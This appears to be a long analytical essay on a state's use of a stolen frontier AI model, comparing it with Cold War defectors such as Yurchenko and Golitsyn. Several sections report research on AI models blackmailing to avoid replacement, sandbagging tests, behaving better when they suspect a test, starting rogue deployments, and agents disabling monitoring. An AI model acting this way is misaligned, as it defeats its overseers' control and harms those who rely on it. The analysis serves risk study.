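As a harbored AI ages, some of the danger comes from what it has made. A misaligned model that writes software could leave weaknesses in it, and one that helps to train a successor could pass on its tendencies through the training data or overlook faults when it evaluates the new model. CNAS warns that a single failure of this kind could spread to later and more capable systems. Even code that the AI wrote without deliberate weaknesses would become a liability, because, as Foreign Policy points out, newer models will attack software that older ones wrote. A host that relied on a 2026 model for its programs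 would have to defend them against 2028 models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, gives some evidence of how far an AI system could get by acting against the organization that runs it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring, so a thorough investigation would probably have found it and shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in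 the following months.

METR's conclusion is a judgment about what was plausible, and it did not claim to have found a rogue deployment. The companies could withdraw quietly before approving the use of their confidential information, and could remove details from the public report. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Still, these companies had built the models and employed people to watch them. A host with only stolen weights would initially know less about how the model normally behaves, so a small unauthorized deployment might survive longer there.

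A harbored AI becomes easier for its host to monitor as it ages, as long as the system stays unchanged. A frozen copy of a model from early 2026 keeps roughly the abilities that METR assessed, while the models that could monitor it keep improving. CNAS notes that one model can check another reliably only if it is about as capable and sufficiently independent. Based on the ECI, which measures general ability rather than hacking alone, open-weight models would catch up with a stolen frontier model after about seven months, and the host could then use one of them as a checker. Independence is harder to guarantee, because a model trained on the harbored AI's answers may have picked up the same faults. The checker would also have to read the same secret files, so a second system that the host may not fully trust would have the access that made the first one dangerous.

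### Why a state under pressure might accept the risk

A cautious host could tightly restrict its old system and lose some of the benefit, but a state at war may feel that it needs the full benefit. Kempkey and colleagues examine wars other than direct conflicts between great powers, including civil and proxy wars, and suggest three ways such wars could make people more likely to lose control of an AI system. A government short of time could deploy a system before establishing that it is safe. A government that has lost officials and soldiers could let AI take over work that people used to supervise. And outsiders would find it harder to notice that a system in a war zone was out of control, to prove what had happened, and to get in to stop it.

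All of this would apply especially to a harbored AI. A host at war might have no time to test the system and no access to newer models that could replace it. The host would then keep relying on the aging system, whose lead would last longer than usual, and might give it more authority each year.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses. They decline to put numbers on it because that would suggest more precision than they have, and they say there is little direct evidence of how conflict affects such risks. They also give good reasons why the hypothesis could be wrong. Commanders may become more cautious in war, since an unpredictable weapon can lose a battle. Safer systems may prove just as fast and capable, in which case a government would give up nothing by choosing them. AI could strengthen a weak administration if it helps officials rather than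 replacing them. Ordinary commercial competition might also create just as much pressure as war.

A government doesn't have to be desperate to accept this trade in its stated policy. CNAS quotes the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, in which the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The department was writing about systems from developers it could sue, question or stop paying. A host could do none of these things to the developer of a stolen model, so the same attitude would expose it to more risk. But a strategy document is only weak evidence of what commanders would let a system do.

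### False defectors and returning ones

Hosts have long faced a similar danger from human defectors, who may secretly still work for the origin side or may change their minds and go home with whatever they have learned. A false defector who misleads analysts can distort their judgment for years, and the analysts may pass the error on to colleagues who never met the defector.

One person can still only be in one place at a time, read a limited number of files and remember part of their contents. A host can limit the harm further by keeping the person away from its current work, as the Soviet Union did with its German rocket specialists. It can also arrest a false defector, who then sees no new secrets.

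A harbored AI doesn't have these natural limits. A host with enough chips could run tens of thousands of agents at once. If one official in a large ministry is disloyal, the others might notice, but agents running on the same weights would tend to share the same hidden aims. The host can restrict what each copy sees, as the Soviet Union did with the Germans, but it would lose much of the benefit of running so many.

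The host can test an AI system in a way it could never test a person, by putting a copy through the same situation a thousand times with small changes and looking for differences in behavior. It can also delete every copy it holds as soon as it finds something wrong. But the programs, reports and training data that the system had produced would remain, and the host would have to work out which of them it could still trust.

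## How defectors and AI systems behave when their usefulness runs out

A defector can usually see the end of the debriefing coming, since each answer leaves less to tell. Someone in that position might ration the remaining secrets, exaggerate, become indispensable, or leave or resist. A harbored AI could in principle do the same, but each response requires certain aims and some ability to look ahead:

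| Response | What the sheltered party must want | What it must foresee or be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ration | Something the host will still be able to give later, such as money or safety | Predict that the host's interest will end, and control what it tells |
| Exaggerate | The host's continued attention | Guess what the host hopes to hear and cannot check |
| Become indispensable | A lasting place with the host | Predict what work the host will need next, perhaps years ahead |
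| Leave or resist | Something the host will not give | Find somewhere else to go, or a way to do harm |

The same behavior can occur without any plan. People forget things, boast, enjoy their work and get homesick. A language model may overstate what it knows because its training rewarded confident answers. A copy that starts every session from the same file can't ration its secrets over several months unless it has notes on what it has already revealed.

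### Vitaly Yurchenko

Colonel Vitaly Yurchenko of the KGB walked into the US consulate in Rome on August 1, 1985, and reached a CIA safe house in Virginia the next day. Within two or three hours he had revealed that two Americans had spied for Moscow, according to *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed his Mind* (Fagone, 2018). He didn't know their names, but his clues led to Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had fired, and Ronald Pelton, who had worked for the National Security Agency. He then gave details of 55 to 60 KGB assets in America and kept a pad by his bed to write down more at night.

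He may have shared his secrets freely instead of rationing them because he expected to die soon and had little reason to save them. He told the Americans that he was dying of stomach cancer, which had recently killed his mother.

After a month his enthusiasm faded. In late September the CIA took him to Montreal to see a former lover, who called him a traitor and shut the door. There he read in a newspaper that the CIA had caught an important defector. The Americans had promised him secrecy to protect his wife and son in the Soviet Union, and he told his CIA handler that they had betrayed him. Then he learned that he might have to testify in court. When a CIA officer told him that he had only a minor bowel disorder, the officer was surprised that the good news seemed to crush him. He now faced perhaps decades in a foreign country, and had already given away his most valuable secrets.

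On November 2 Yurchenko left his CIA guard in a Washington restaurant and walked to the Soviet embassy. Two days later he told reporters that the CIA had kidnapped and drugged him, and on November 6 he flew to Moscow.

But his usefulness had not run out. The CIA was still pressing him for information (Los Angeles Times, *CIA's Mole Plot Opens Layers of Deceit*, 1994). He seems to have left because he was lonely and the host had broken a promise, so his case is weak evidence about how defectors react when the host loses interest.

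Yurchenko's case would be no evidence of how defectors behave if the KGB had sent him, as some American officials believed. Time's *The Spy Who Returned to the Cold* reported their argument that a genuine defector with his access would have set off a flood of arrests and expulsions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yurchenko* pointed to the timing of his press conference, two weeks before a summit in Geneva. Soviet leaders would hardly have allowed it unless the KGB had assured them he would behave.

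Gertz (1986) reports in *Yurchenko defection grows suspect* that the heads of the CIA and the FBI both vouched for Yurchenko, though with some trepidation. William Webster of the FBI thought it would have been "an act of folly" for Moscow to give up valuable information for publicity. But an expert quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1985) said everybody had wanted to believe Yurchenko because earlier hunts for Soviet moles had caused so much turmoil.

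The doubts returned in 1994, when the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had helped debrief Yurchenko while spying for Moscow. Perhaps the KGB had sacrificed Howard and Pelton, who were no longer useful to it, to protect Ames. After the Soviet Union collapsed, however, former KGB officers told their American counterparts that the defection had been real. They had little to gain by admitting that a colonel had betrayed them. Their account also explains why the KGB gave Yurchenko a medal. It knew from its moles what he had told the Americans, and punishing him might have revealed that it knew. Some American officers remained unconvinced, but the evidence favors the view that he really defected and then changed his mind.

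Yurchenko may still have withheld one secret, Ames's name. A former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that the name could have been his "currency", since a defector who has told everything has nothing left to bargain with. Another thought it entirely plausible that Yurchenko didn't know it, because only three or four people in a service would know about such an agent. More than eight years later, people who knew the case well still couldn't tell whether he had withheld the name or never known it.

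### Anatoliy Golitsyn

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Helsinki on December 15, 1961. He brought 23 documents and asked for $10 million to fight the Soviet system. He had one lead about spies inside the CIA, an agent called Sasha who had worked in Germany. At one point he ruled out the possibility that the KGB had anyone there as high as a country desk. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) traces how his claims grew from there.

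In September 1962 Golitsyn "went on strike" and refused further debriefing. He demanded meetings with senior officials and saw the director of the CIA 11 times. In February 1963 he moved to Britain, but was back by August. He now wanted the CIA and FBI to treat him as an equal and open their files to him, so that he could find Soviet agents by applying what he knew of KGB methods. In October 1964 he named five CIA employees as Soviet moles and said there could well be 30.

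Only Sasha turned out to be real. The CIA identified him as Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had stopped working for it in 1961. Golitsyn had worked out the other accusations from his general knowledge of the KGB and from the CIA files he was allowed to read. The FBI left the joint investigation in February 1965 and broke off contact with Golitsyn that July. By then the accusations had damaged innocent officers' careers. Congress later compensated one of them for his forced resignation, and another's family for the harm to his career.

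Golitsyn had in effect turned himself from a source into an analyst. His stock of secrets was small and aging, but he could keep producing theories as long as someone gave him files. He also helped discredit a competitor, Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer who defected in 1964. Golitsyn insisted that Moscow had sent Nosenko, and advised from behind the scenes while the CIA interrogated him in isolation. Nosenko eventually provided information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 agents or contacts. A host that lets a harbored AI evaluate its possible replacements would similarly risk the AI discrediting a useful one.

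It is less clear that Golitsyn exaggerated to stay useful. He had made grand claims from the start, including that Stalin had personally listened to his proposals for reforming the KGB when Golitsyn was 26. He also kept defending his theories in books decades after they had stopped winning him access, which suggests he believed them.

The host also encouraged Golitsyn. In August 1962 he said that the split between China and the Soviet Union was genuine. One of his debriefers wondered aloud whether it might be a deception, and soon Golitsyn was arguing that it was. James Angleton, the head of CIA counterintelligence, already thought that the KGB had deceived the West on a huge scale, and welcomed a defector who agreed. Royden relies heavily on internal studies that CIA officers wrote after Angleton's forced retirement, when his critics had won the argument. But the evidence that Golitsyn's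 claims grew doesn't depend on how those officers judged his motives.

### Selling the story

Most defectors had no patron like Angleton. Riehle (2024) explains in *Everybody Needs Help Sometimes* that pianists and dancers could go on performing, but intelligence officers had few skills that a civilian employer would pay for. Many therefore sold their life stories. Igor Gouzenko reportedly received $50,000 for a series of magazine articles in 1947, and Yuri Rastvorov, a Soviet interior ministry officer who defected in Japan, received $25,000 for another series in 1954.

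A defector can sell the same knowledge twice, first to a government and then to the public in a published story, but material for publication runs out just as secrets do. Leiba Feldbin, better known as Alexander Orlov, published a successful book about Stalin's crimes in 1953. When he offered a university press another manuscript in the late 1960s, every reviewer rejected it, citing many unsubstantiated claims.

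Defectors also depended on journalists, activists and former intelligence officers to publish their accounts, and these helpers often had their own views to promote. A book by the KGB defector Stanislav Levchenko deals mostly with his co-author's field, events from long before Levchenko's career. Exaggeration can therefore come from the helpers as well as from the defector.

A few defectors found lasting work with their hosts. Petr Deryabin, another KGB defector, worked for the CIA as a contractor until 1981. He had to be useful in a new way, by writing and translating, and the CIA still had a journalist rewrite one of his drafts because he had added fictional details.

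### Models that face replacement

AI systems have no careers comparable to those of defectors, so the evidence about them comes from staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model managed a company's email and was instructed to promote American competitiveness. It could read that the company was abandoning that goal, that an executive planned to replace the model the same afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair.

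The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent, while some other models did so far less often. In a control condition with neither a planned replacement nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Some models used blackmail over a planned replacement alone, even when the new system would pursue the same goal. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the harmful behavior but didn't eliminate it.

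An obvious criticism is that the scenario was contrived, because it left the model few good options and put the plan to replace it in the same inbox as a secret it could use to stop the replacement. Lynch and colleagues agree that real deployments are messier and usually offer more choices. They defend the design as a way to find dangerous behavior before it appears in practice. At the time, they knew of no case in a real deployment.

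The researchers also checked whether the model was just playing along with an obvious test. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was in a test. A model's stated conclusion may not reflect what drives its behavior, but the difference suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are.

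The threat in the blackmail experiment was only hours away. A harbored AI would lose its usefulness more slowly, over several months, as the next-best system caught up. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey paper that includes text from the Anthropic study, mentions that a model might act in advance against a threat that isn't yet imminent. The blackmail experiment didn't test this. Acting early would require more foresight, and the model would have to keep its aim across many sessions.

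These results also may not hold for the models of late 2026, because developers have had more than a year to train against this kind of blackmail and a newer model may recognize such a well-known scenario. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are better evidence of what recent models will do on real systems, but they were trying to pass a test, and nobody was threatening to replace them. A host therefore has reason to worry that its system will take harmful actions on its own initiative, even if the system isn't trying to preserve itself.

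### Deliberate underperformance

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with a document describing what would happen afterwards. In one version, the document said that a high score would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 percent of the questions correctly when it had a reason to do well, but only 34 percent when a high score would lead to that removal. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 also did worse in that version.

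These models are even older, and the researchers had put the incentive where the models would find it. The experiment shows that a model can lower its score in response to a stated consequence, but not how often models do so unprompted.

A harbored AI would often have the opposite incentive. If it wants to avoid replacement, it needs to look better than the next-best system, so it would have more reason to exaggerate its abilities than to underperform. It might still hold back if it objects to a particular task, or if the host might restrict or delete a system that seems too capable. It might also ration its improvements if the host rewarded each one. If the host threatens to delete the system both for being dangerous and for being weak, the system has a reason to aim for a score in between.

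### Can the host make a credible promise?

If the sheltered party misbehaves because it expects the host to discard it, a promise of good treatment might help. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes deals with AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims but are too weak to seize control. A developer might ask a retired model to point out where its copies had sabotaged research, and promise it some resources in return. The model might accept because it has no better way to advance its aims, especially if later systems are unlikely to share them. The proposal depends on the model having lasting aims and believing the promise.

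Defectors have often had reason to doubt such promises. Victor Gundarev, a KGB colonel who defected in Athens in February 1986, wrote to the director of the CIA three years later that the many promises he had received as a "fresh lemon" were still only promises. *It's Cold Coming Out* (Wise, 1989) reports that Gundarev had telephoned the Soviet embassy to ask for a meeting about what might happen if he went home. The CIA replied that it had paid him a substantial amount and that some of his complaints were false. Wise wrote mostly about unhappy defectors, so his cases don't show how common such disputes were.

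William Geimer, whose foundation helped defectors, told Wise that the CIA had committed to supporting the most important ones for life if necessary, but hadn't told them. Keeping them uncertain gave the agency more control. That may work while a host wants obedience, but it loses the main benefit of a promise, which is that the recipient can stop worrying about the future.

A promise is easier to believe when whoever made it would lose something by breaking it. After defecting in 1938, Feldbin reportedly told the Soviet secret police that he would keep quiet if they left his mother-in-law in peace. As long as he had secrets to reveal and they could reach her, each side had a reason to keep the bargain. A defector who has told the host everything no longer has secrets that give the host a reason to keep its promises.

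A fixed end date makes this worse. Suppose the host rewards the harbored AI at the end of each month, and both sides know that a better model will replace it in seven months. After the seventh month the host wants no more work, so it has no reason to give the last reward. If the system foresees this, it won't do honest work in the seventh month. The host then gains nothing by giving the reward for the sixth month either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

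An uncertain end date helps. Let v be the monthly value of honest work beyond what the next-best system could do, c the monthly cost of the reward, and q the chance each month that the arrangement could continue for another. If the host breaks its promise, it saves c but loses all later cooperation. With v and c constant, it does better to keep the promise as long as

c ≤ q × v

If the work's value v is 10 and the reward costs 4, the promise is credible when q is at least 40 percent. If a better alternative reduces v to 5, q must be at least 80 percent, and once v falls below 4, no value of q is high enough. The host's promise therefore stops being credible while the harbored AI is still somewhat better than the alternative. It stops being credible sooner if both sides expect v to keep falling.

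This calculation assumes that the system remembers a broken promise. Gundarev remembered the one made to him, but a host can restart an AI from the original file and make the same offer again. The host can also make different offers to a thousand copies, see which offer gets the best work, and honor none of them. A system that understood this would have little reason to believe anything the host told it.

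The host would need to commit itself in a way the system could check, for example by giving the reward in advance to a third party the host did not control. Concern for its reputation could also help. Donald Jameson, a former CIA officer, told Wise that treating defectors well might encourage others to come. A developer that expects to deal with many generations of models has a similar reason to be honest with them, but a state that stole one model may never need another to trust it.

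Some promises cost little enough to keep even without such pressure. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A host could make the same promise, since the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 fit on a two-terabyte drive. But the promise would help only if the system cared about being preserved, and the host would give up the option of deleting a system it had come to fear.

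### What falling output tells the host

When a defector has less and less to say, the host can't easily tell whether the secrets have run out or the defector is keeping some back. With a frozen AI, exhaustion is less likely. If it does clearly worse on the same tasks with the same software and settings, its underlying ability hasn't changed, so the host should look for a technical fault or deliberate underperformance. A system that has held back since it arrived is harder to detect because its performance never drops.

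Other sources can often confirm what a defector says. Yurchenko's debriefers asked him questions whose answers they already knew, and FBI agents compared the transcripts with their own files. The FBI investigated Golitsyn's accusation against the CIA officer Peter Karlow and concluded in 1963 that Karlow was not Sasha, although the CIA still pressed him to resign. Such checks can expose a false claim but are much worse at finding an omission. But a secret that one defector withholds usually exists somewhere else, in an archive or another officer's memory. One of Moscow's own people eventually exposed Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who had spied for it.

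An ability an AI has never used leaves no such trace. If the host stole a model that was already on sale, it can compare the model's results with published scores, but lower results might only mean that the host's software is worse than the developer's. An internal model may have no published scores.

AISI tested ways of finding hidden ability in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained several models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Further training brought out the hidden ability, even with a single correct demonstration of the task, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

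Suppose a host thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its system is holding back. If such training raises the scores of 90 percent of systems that hold back and 30 percent of those that don't, an improvement raises the host's estimate to only 25 percent, since 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. The host would have a better system, but that system probably had not been holding back.

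## Whether to use a harbored AI at once or hold it in reserve

A host that suspects its AI system of holding back, or worse, could leave it switched off until it knows more. Intelligence services rarely treat defectors that way. The National Security Council's *Exploitation of Soviet and Satellite Defectors Outside the United States* (1950) required the CIA to give other American agencies "immediate access to the defector in the field". The Director of Central Intelligence's *The Defector Program Abroad* (1976) required officials to pass on any warning of imminent hostilities as a matter of "immediate priority", and to find out as quickly as possible whether the defector was genuine.

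Hosts had good reason to question defectors quickly. If a defector's secrets have a half-life of six months, a host that waits three months loses 29 percent of their value, even if the origin side does nothing to change them.

A host loses little by asking early, because it can hear a secret without acting on it. Under both directives, officials handled publicity separately and coordinated it with the State Department, and the 1976 rules put intelligence ahead of propaganda. Britain brought the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin out of Russia in 1992 with six trunks of notes on secret operations, and didn't officially announce his defection until 1999.

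A service can really hold a person in reserve only by leaving them at their old post, and the 1976 rules required agencies to consider that option before they encouraged anyone to defect. After the defection, the service has little left to hold back for later. Joseph Augustyn, who ran the CIA's center for resettling defectors from 1999 to 2001, recalls in The Cipher Brief's *The Dangerous Business of Exfiltrating Spies* that many people regarded the defectors who reached him as "washed up spies".

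### When to use up a secret

Acting on a secret is riskier than hearing it. If an intelligence service foils a plan it could have learned about only by reading a rival's coded messages, it may lose the ability to read them. Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) deals with whether to use or hold back cracked codes, double agents and new weapons. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) extended the analysis to "cyber resources", meaning ways into a particular target's computers. A typical example is knowledge of a software flaw that the maker hasn't discovered.

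Such resources don't last. An attacker needs a flaw, a way to reach it, and code that does something useful once inside, and the target can take away any of these. Someone else may find the flaw, the maker may publish a fix, and users may install it before the attacker acts. How long this takes depends on the target as well as the weapon, since a careless organization may leave a known flaw open for years. Large states suffer less from these losses because they can afford to keep replacing them.

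Using the resource usually shortens its useful life further, but doesn't always end it at once. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the attacker can strike again until the target notices the attack, finds the flaw and writes a fix.

Axelrod and Iliev describe a resource by two probabilities. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work in the next period, say a year from now, if its owner uses it today. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work then if its owner leaves it alone. The owner knows how much is at stake today (s), but only how likely various stakes are in the future. The best policy is to choose a threshold, T, and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. If G(T) is the average gain from each use under that policy, and w is the discount applied to a gain that comes a year later, the resource's value V is

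V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV

The part before the plus sign between the two main terms covers years when the owner uses the resource, and the rest covers years when the owner waits. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

In the main example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, w is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of survival. With a persistence of 0.1, S is 0.05. An owner who uses the resource on every roll gains an average of 3.5 per roll, so V is 3.5/(0.91 + 0.045), or about 3.66. With a persistence of 0.9, S is 0.45, and the owner does best to wait for a 3 or higher. Such a roll comes up two times in three and brings 4.5 on average, so V is 3/(0.19 + 0.27), or about 6.52.

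| Use the resource on a roll of | Value if P = 0.1 | Value if P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.66 | 5.88 |
| 3 or more | 3.19 | 6.52 |
| 6 only | 1.09 | 3.88 |

An owner should therefore use a resource that will soon be worthless, even for a small gain, and can be choosier with one that lasts. Rare, very large stakes are another reason to wait. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the more persistent resource should wait for a 16 or a 32. That policy is worth about 24.6, compared with 17.6 for using the resource on every roll.

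A blogger at the University of Kent objected that using the model requires guessing some probabilities and measuring things nobody can measure, such as the effect of an attack. This is a fair criticism of using it to choose a date. It weakens the comparison between the two columns less, because that comparison depends only on one resource lasting much longer than the other.

Axelrod and Iliev consider one of their cases, China's halt of rare earth exports in September 2010, a mistake. China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. It halted exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China could have kept its hold over its customers for years if it had not used that hold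 in 2010.

### Why the model fits an AI system only in part

One use can finish off a software flaw, but not an AI system. If use doesn't reduce the chance of survival at all, S equals P, and the formula becomes

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / (1 − wP)

The threshold now affects only the top line, the average gain per year, which is highest when the owner uses the resource every time. In the die example, with S and P both at 0.8, using the resource every time is worth 12.5, while waiting for a 6 is worth only 3.57. At least on these grounds, a host that can use its system without losing it has no reason to hold it in reserve.

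Persistence also means something different here. The file will probably survive for as long as the host wants it, but the lead over the next-best system shrinks whether or not anyone runs the file. If the lead starts at 8 points, lasts seven months and shrinks steadily, and if the system's extra value in any month is proportional to its lead, a late start is expensive:

| Start of use | Lead at that point | Share of the total advantage still available |
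|---|---|---|
| At once | 8.0 points | 100% |
| After 1 month | 6.9 points | 73% |
| After 2 months | 5.7 points | 51% |
| After 3 months | 4.6 points | 33% |
| After 5 months | 2.3 points | 8% |

Waiting two months uses up less than a third of the time but about half of the advantage, because the system is most valuable in the first months. The host should therefore run it early, on as many chips as it can spare, since it loses more by leaving chips idle in the first month than in the sixth.

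A host that can keep improving the system has less reason to rush. If its improvements extend the lead to 14 months, a host that waits two months loses 27 percent of the advantage instead of 49 percent. But improving the system means running it and studying its mistakes, so a host that keeps it in storage can't easily get this benefit.

### What visible use gives away

A host can use a harbored AI for tasks such as translation or research entirely inside its own buildings. Using it to attack other states reaches beyond those buildings and might reveal that the host has the system.

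The origin side would have trouble proving from the attack alone that its AI was used. Many of the methods that *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) reviews involve asking a model chosen questions and studying its answers, which a host would hardly let the developer do. Other methods use text the model has left behind, but according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), techniques that rely only on a model's outputs are less reliable than those with access to its inner workings, because outputs vary from one run to the next. The developer would more likely become suspicious because a state had suddenly begun carrying out attacks that none of its known systems could manage. That clue weakens with time, because once open-weight models are equally good at hacking, anyone might have carried out the attack.

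A developer that does find out can warn likely targets. It could also run its own copy of the model to search for the flaws the stolen copy would probably find, and have them fixed. Its government might restrict chip sales to the host or retaliate in other ways. The host would still have the model but, as with the rare earths, could do less with it.

A host may therefore want to save a conspicuous operation for a crisis. Suppose carrying it out today would make it impossible later, and the chance of a crisis is 5 percent each month. If the host's lead lasts seven months, the chance that a crisis begins in that time is about 30 percent, so the operation would have to be worth more than three times as much in a crisis to justify waiting. With a lead of 14 months, the chance is 51 percent, and the operation would have to be worth about twice as much. Both multiples are too low, because they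 ignore how the lead shrinks while the host waits. A host that knows when the crisis will begin, perhaps because it is planning the war itself, has much better odds.

A host that holds the system in reserve can still use it to look for flaws in the rival's networks and keep a list of them. These flaws behave like the cyber resources that Axelrod and Iliev describe, and they may not stay usable for long. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that researchers had independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two popular browsers over three years. They also argued that a flaw is less likely to stay usable as more effort goes into searching for flaws, and AI systems are now adding to that effort. The rush of disclosures in October 2026 suggests that the 3 to 5 percent figure is far too optimistic for an attacker today.

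Codebreaking offers a stronger reason for secrecy. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting, mentions a warning from the US National Security Agency that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies seriously threaten encryption. American authorities described the danger as neither immediate nor general, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence for anything more specific. But if a harbored AI found a way to break a common cipher, its host would want the discovery as soon as possible and would want to keep it secret. The host could then read messages it had collected years earlier, and keep reading new ones until its rivals changed their encryption.

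A host that leaves the system idle until a crisis also loses the chance to practice using it. Its engineers would have to learn to run the model, and its analysts would have to learn when to distrust it, just when the government needed answers.

### Turning a short lead into lasting assets

The host can also use its early months to make things that will still be useful after the lead is gone, such as scientific results, software, trained staff or models of its own. Because these all come from a system whose aims the host can't verify, the host has to check them before relying on them, and some are harder to check than others.

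A mathematical proof is the easiest result to check if the system writes it in a form that a proof-checking program can read, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem is the one the host wanted. For a result in chemistry or medicine, a laboratory has to repeat the experiment, which can take months no matter how many copies of the AI are running.

Tests can show that a program does what the host ordered on the inputs testers tried, but they are much worse at showing that it does nothing else. A deliberate weakness would appear on an input testers were unlikely to choose, so reviewers who didn't depend on the harbored AI would have to read the code that handles passwords, updates and outside connections.

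After working with the system for half a year, staff may have learned a great deal from it, or they may only have learned to ask it for answers. The host can find out by giving them problems to solve without it. Outside experts should mark the answers, since people who learned from the system may share its mistakes. The risk that staff will come to depend on the system should be taken seriously, partly because in East Germany heavier spying to obtain technology was associated with fewer patents later on.

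The host might also train its own model on the system's answers, a method called distillation. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that US agencies called Chinese distillation tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". A host with the weights could distill the system on its own chips, where no developer could notice the traffic and close the account. To find out whether the new model had inherited the harbored AI's faults, the host would have to compare it with a model trained without that AI's answers and investigate where the two differed.

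The value of this conversion depends on what the next-best system could soon do. If the harbored AI writes a program in January that an open-weight model will be able to write in August, the host gets a seven-month head start. The program is still useful after August, but by then the host could have got it without the harbored AI. The head start is worth most when the rest of the work is slow, as with running an experiment or building a factory, because a competitor who gets an equally good model in August still has to spend months on that work. Trained people are a similar case, provided they have really learned something.

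### How haste weakens the checks

A host in a hurry will be tempted to spend less time checking the AI's work, because running more copies increases the output but not the number of competent reviewers. Suppose one program in a hundred contains a deliberate weakness. Reviewers who take their time can check 200 programs and catch 90 percent of the weaknesses, which leaves 0.2 on average. Now suppose they spend half as long on each program and catch only half of the weaknesses. They can check 400 programs, but an average of 2 weaknesses remain, which is ten times as many in twice as much software.

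These catch rates are invented, and for some kinds of work a quick check is nearly as good as a slow one. But the host needs its most careful reviews in the first months, when it has had the least time to learn how the system behaves, and the lead is also largest then.

Haste can spoil an operation even when everyone involved is loyal. Axelrod and Iliev describe Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which spread to 30,000 workstations. The company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the malware suggested that its programmers had rushed, presumably because Iran wanted to show that it would retaliate for Stuxnet, the computer worm that had damaged its nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet's designers had taken great care, and it had escaped detection for 17 months.

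One compromise is to run the system at full speed on an isolated network, store what it produces, and check most of it later. This works well for proofs and old intercepted documents but badly for software, because by the time anyone checks a stored program, an open-weight model may be able to write a new one that raises less suspicion.

### The case for waiting

The strongest reason to wait is that a frozen system gets easier to check as it ages. In a year, researchers may have better ways to find hidden aims, and a host could use newer models to check work that its experts must now review by hand.

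Whether the host should wait depends on how much harm it fears. Suppose the total advantage of immediate use is worth 100, and the host sees a 10 percent chance that the system is misaligned and would do harm worth H. Starting now is then worth 100 − 0.1H. Suppose also that a test available in two months will catch 80 percent of misaligned systems and never flag an aligned one. Waiting for the test cuts the advantage to 51, and the 8 percent chance of having to give up the system lowers its expected value to about 47. The expected harm falls to 0.02H, so waiting is better if H is above roughly 660, or between six and seven times the total advantage of immediate use.

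H is probably far smaller than that for a translation service on an isolated network, but it could easily be that large for a system with access to weapons or to the whole government's files. The host can therefore start at once with work that is easy to contain and check, and delay the dangerous uses. It should also be skeptical of the two months, because a promised test may come late or miss more than its makers expect. After seven months there is no lead left to protect.

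Recent news about monitoring gives little reason for optimism. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) summarizes the complaint California filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the state's attorney general, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The attorney general was making a case against the company, whose spokesperson replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

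If supervision does get harder as AI systems become more capable, that is less of a problem for a host with a frozen copy than for a developer. But if the host retrains the copy while holding it in reserve, the host would have to start its tests again.

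## When the host gains by keeping the system and when by discarding it

A host that puts its system to work at once still has to decide when to stop. It should usually stop before an open-weight model has fully caught up, because a small lead may not be worth the expense of running the harbored AI and the chance of serious harm each month.

### The stopping rule

Let n(t) be the net value of running the harbored AI in month t:

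n(t) = value of the lead − running cost − expected loss

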